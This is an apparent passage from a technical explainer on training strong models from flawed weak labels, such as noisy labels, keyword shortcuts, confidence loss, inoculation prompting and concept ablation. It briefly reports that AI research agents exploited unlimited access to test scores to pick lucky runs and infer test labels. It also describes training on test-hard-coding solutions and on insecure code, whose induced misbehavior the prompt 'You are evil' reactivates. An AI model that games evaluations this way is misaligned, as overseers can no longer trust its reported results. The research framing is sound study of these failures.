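A few wrong labels can make a debiasing method fail. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested debiasing methods on digits whose color always matched their class, after replacing 1% of the labels with random ones. The only exceptions to the color rule were therefore mislabeled images. Training with *Learning from Failure* collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover, though the other methods tolerated the wrong labels.

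Lee and Byun (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, warn that examples with a high loss may simply be mislabeled, so they give more weight to examples the model is uncertain about. This helps with scattered mistakes, but a student that has learned the "brilliant" shortcut is certain about all 1,000 labels, so there are no uncertain examples to give more weight to.

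In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from wrong labels on Waterbirds. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the worst-group accuracy of one loss-based method fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. They then flipped labels only in the minority groups, which is closer to what a heuristic labeler does. A method that corrects labels by looking at similar examples scored 88.1% with 10% of the minority labels wrong but 7.5% with 60% wrong, because it can't correct an image's label once most of the image's neighbors are mislabeled.

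Their own method, POTER, held up much better, with 78.3% at the same 60%. It uses a validation set with clean labels and known groups. A training image labeled "waterbird" gets more weight if its pretrained features resemble those of validation images of waterbirds on land. The weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where f measures how much more the training set would differ from those validation images if it contained more of that image, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. But a labeler that goes entirely by background mislabels 100% of the minority images. Every image labeled "waterbird" then shows water, so POTER has no waterbirds on land to favor.

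### Letting the student overrule its labels

If the exceptions are mislabeled, the student's own opinion may be a better guide than the labels. Burns and colleagues' *confidence loss* partly replaces each label with the student's current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is cross-entropy. The student's own answer is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1, using a cutoff that makes half of each batch positive. Using this loss is the same as training toward a target of (1 − α) × label + α × own answer.

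For example, the keyword rule labels an unfavorable review positive (1) because it contains "brilliant". The student gives the review only a 20% probability of being positive, so its own answer is 0. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. This is only 0.05 above the student's prediction, whereas the original label is 0.80 above it, so the push toward positive is one-sixteenth as strong. The student still classifies the review as negative. With α = 0.5, the target would be 0.5, and the student would move toward favoring neither label.

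Now suppose the student has already learned the keyword and gives the same review a 90% probability of being positive. Its own answer is 1, so the target is 1 for any α. The loss then makes the student more confident in the shortcut.

The outcome therefore depends on what the student has learned by the time α becomes large. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Even with the higher maximum, the labels have more than half the weight for the first 13% of training, or about 267 examples in two passes through the film reviews. In the Bayesian calculation, 28 examples were enough to overturn million-to-one odds in favor of sentiment, though gradient training may be slower to switch.

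The method worked very well for large students with small supervisors. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The method slightly hurt some smaller students, and it helped little when every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict.

EleutherAI also tested the confidence loss in its experiments with smaller open models. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither of two significance tests was conclusive (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). Burns and colleagues also found that it had little effect for models of about this size.

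EleutherAI tried other ways to rely more on the student's existing knowledge, mostly without success. In one, the trained student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy of the student learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. In another, they trained a probe on the student's activations and discarded the 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak labels. This did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that ordinary training may already elicit most of what the student knows about these tasks.

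Burns and colleagues had similar trouble with standard ways of limiting what a student learns, including stronger penalties on the weights and updating only a small part of the model. They note that such limits may matter more when the student can easily fit the supervisor's mistakes, as it can with a keyword rule. They also tried *bootstrapping*, in which a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. This helped on chess puzzles but only slightly on language tasks. If the weak model's labels follow a keyword rule, the first student in the chain could learn that rule and pass it on to the next.

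### Estimating which labels are wrong

The confidence loss treats all labels as equally reliable. A developer can instead estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. An AI agent in Anthropic's April 2026 project found a way to do this without clean labels. Its method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the hand-tuned methods and 0.97 for the project's best method.

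Wen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its average preference is the starting estimate.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and whether the two agree.
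3. Combine the starting estimate with the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible correct label.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to repeat the estimates. The agent's version does this twice.

For the film reviews, Bayes' rule gives

odds of favorable = starting odds × P(label if favorable) / P(label if unfavorable).

The rule labels two unfavorable reviews positive because they contain "brilliant". If the method uses only the fact that the supervisor is right 80% of the time, each label multiplies the odds that the review is favorable by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If it also uses the fact that the rule labels every review containing "brilliant" positive, the label is equally likely whether the review is favorable or unfavorable, so the odds stay the same.

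| Student's starting probability that the review is favorable | After the label, knowing only that the supervisor is 80% accurate | After the label, knowing the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% |
| 30% | 63% | 30% |

If the method isn't given the keyword, it corrects the label only when the student starts out fairly confident. The agent's version has no features for particular words, so its results would probably resemble those in the middle column. A developer who knew about the keyword could add it as a feature, but the method would then ignore the rule's labels and use only the untrained student's predictions.

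That opinion was too weak when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the label-estimating one. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's preferences poorly, because they had it choose between A and B in a single step, without reasoning first.

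The project's scores may also be somewhat inflated. The agents could check their test scores without limit, and some used this to pick lucky training runs or work out individual test labels. The supervisor was a small language model, so the scores don't show how any of the methods would handle a keyword rule. Several of the methods depend on what is salient to the student. One that reached 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search, which can find a keyword instead of the truth if the keyword is more prominent.

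### Relabeling from a few examples

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, replace the weak labels before fine-tuning. They put a few weakly labeled examples into the strong model's prompt, ask it to answer the remaining training questions, and fine-tune it on its own answers. The examples show the model what kind of answer the developer wants, and the model supplies the content.

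In one example, the goal is to teach a model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, answers in pirate style but wrongly says that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After seeing other examples of such answers, GPT-3.5 keeps the style and names the right actor, Paul Newman. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned directly on Falcon's answers picks up more than the style. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it gives pirate talk and no rhymes, although the original model can easily list some.

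They prove that, in a linear model of the problem, fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's labels can't avoid this kind of damage. Let η be the strength of a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. The student's expected squared error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η/(1 + η))² × (original model's bias)².

With η = 0, the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias. Raising η reduces that bias but brings back the original model's bias toward the wrong kind of answer.

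Relabeling would help with a keyword rule mainly because a prompt holds so few labels. In the Bayesian calculation, each label adds an average of 0.50 nats of evidence for the keyword, so 16 examples would add 8 nats and reduce million-to-one odds in favor of sentiment to about 330 to one. The model would then relabel the other reviews by sentiment, and the student would train on those labels instead of the rule's. With 60 examples in the prompt, the odds would favor the keyword.

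The method is less safe when the model doesn't strongly favor the concept. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any other concept the strong model has learned, but a strong model can detect whether a review contains "brilliant". In Si and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 often used the surface feature for tasks other than sentiment.

### Combining supervisors with different cues

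A second heuristic labeler can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first. Suppose three keyword rules use different words, each label 80% of the film reviews correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

With the vote, the labels also no longer match any one keyword perfectly. A single keyword rule agrees with the majority on 84% of reviews, so sentiment now predicts the labels better than any one keyword does.

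| Training labels | Share that sentiment predicts | Share that one keyword predicts | Average evidence per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword rule | 80% | 100% | 0.50 nats for the keyword |
| Majority vote of three rules | 89.6% | 84% | 0.11 nats for sentiment |
| Only reviews on which all three agree | 98.5% | 100% | 0.08 nats for the keyword |

Keeping only the reviews on which the rules agree gives the most accurate labels, but every keyword then predicts those labels perfectly again. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, starts training on such examples. The less accurate majority labels may be better for avoiding a shortcut.

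The student could still learn to look for all three keywords and take a vote, which would predict every majority label. This rule gains 0.33 nats per example over sentiment, enough to overcome million-to-one odds against it after about 41 examples. But the rule is more complicated than looking for one word, so the student would probably start with stronger odds against it.

Real supervisors are rarely so independent. Several lists of positive words might all mislabel the same sarcastic review as positive, and a vote among supervisors that all use the same cue doesn't remove the shortcut.

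### Naming the shortcut in the prompt

A developer who can describe the shortcut can use *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to use the shortcut to every training prompt, then removes that instruction when using the trained model. The instruction can account for the behavior during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to use the shortcut by default.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a spurious correlation. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were all rated 3 or 4, and the rest were rated lower. In the test data, the correlation was reversed. Adding a sentence to the training prompts saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment greatly improved test accuracy. The best wording recovered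 most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Sentences that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

The wording mattered in other tests too. When the unwanted behavior was agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a math problem, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions with a stronger effect on the model before training usually worked better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. A developer can use this effect to compare wordings before training.

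The restaurant reviews had correct labels, and the researchers had removed the conflict examples, so the cue and the concept fitted the data equally well. Their coding experiment is closer to the case of a heuristic labeler. Every training solution hard-coded the answer to the one visible test instead of solving the problem in general. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these solutions with an inoculation prompt wrote more correct programs than one trained without it. With two of the four prompts, it also did better than before training, probably because the bad solutions still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

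The student may learn less from labels produced by a keyword rule. If the prompt tells the student to label a review positive when it contains "brilliant", the student can already predict all 1,000 labels and has almost nothing left to learn. Training would then protect its understanding of sentiment without improving it. The same happens with Sanh and colleagues' frozen model, which accounts for the shortcut in the student's place. Both approaches are more promising when the supervisor follows the cue only part of the time, because the remaining labels still carry information about the concept.

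Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behavior. Another 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Models trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. Even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some extent. A student inoculated against "brilliant" might likewise rely on that word again if a user's prompt discusses it. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that the protection may weaken with longer training.

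### Removing the cue from the student's activations

*Concept ablation* blocks the cue inside the model. The developer finds the direction in the student's activations that represents the cue and removes it throughout training. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the student works with

h − (h · u)u.

In the linear theory, ablation turns a student that can represent both sentiment and the keyword into the sentiment-only student, which can't copy the keyword rule. Deleting the keyword from the text has a similar purpose, but ablation could also work for a cue such as a confident tone, which has no single word to delete.

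Ablation can fail if the cue and the concept overlap. "Brilliant" expresses approval, so removing everything the model associates with it may also remove part of the model's representation of sentiment. Removing the keyword's direction leaves the sentiment direction intact if the two are perpendicular, but takes away 36% of its squared length if they have a correlation of 0.6. A nonlinear model may also represent the keyword in several places and keep using a copy that the developer missed.

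*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with several alternatives in nine experiments. Each training set paired a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it should not, such as giving harmful advice. On average, ablation offered a worse trade-off between learning the first and avoiding the second than inoculation prompting. A penalty for departing from the original model's behavior did worst overall. The ranking may not hold for a keyword rule, because the experiments tested writing habits rather than classification cues and the uncertainty was large.

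One method trains a small removable component, or *adapter*, to produce the unwanted trait. Developers freeze this adapter, keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. For the film reviews, a developer could train the first adapter on unrelated texts labeled by whether they contain "brilliant". Unlike an inoculation prompt, this method works even if the model can't or won't show the trait when asked.

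One experiment tested this by training a model on answers written in French and then encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher because it couldn't already produce the cipher on request. When trained with an adapter that could already produce the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

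The basic version of the adapter also left far fewer prompts that could bring the unwanted trait back. But the versions that best suppressed unwanted traits generally taught less of the wanted ones. Riché and colleagues found no version that did best on every measure.
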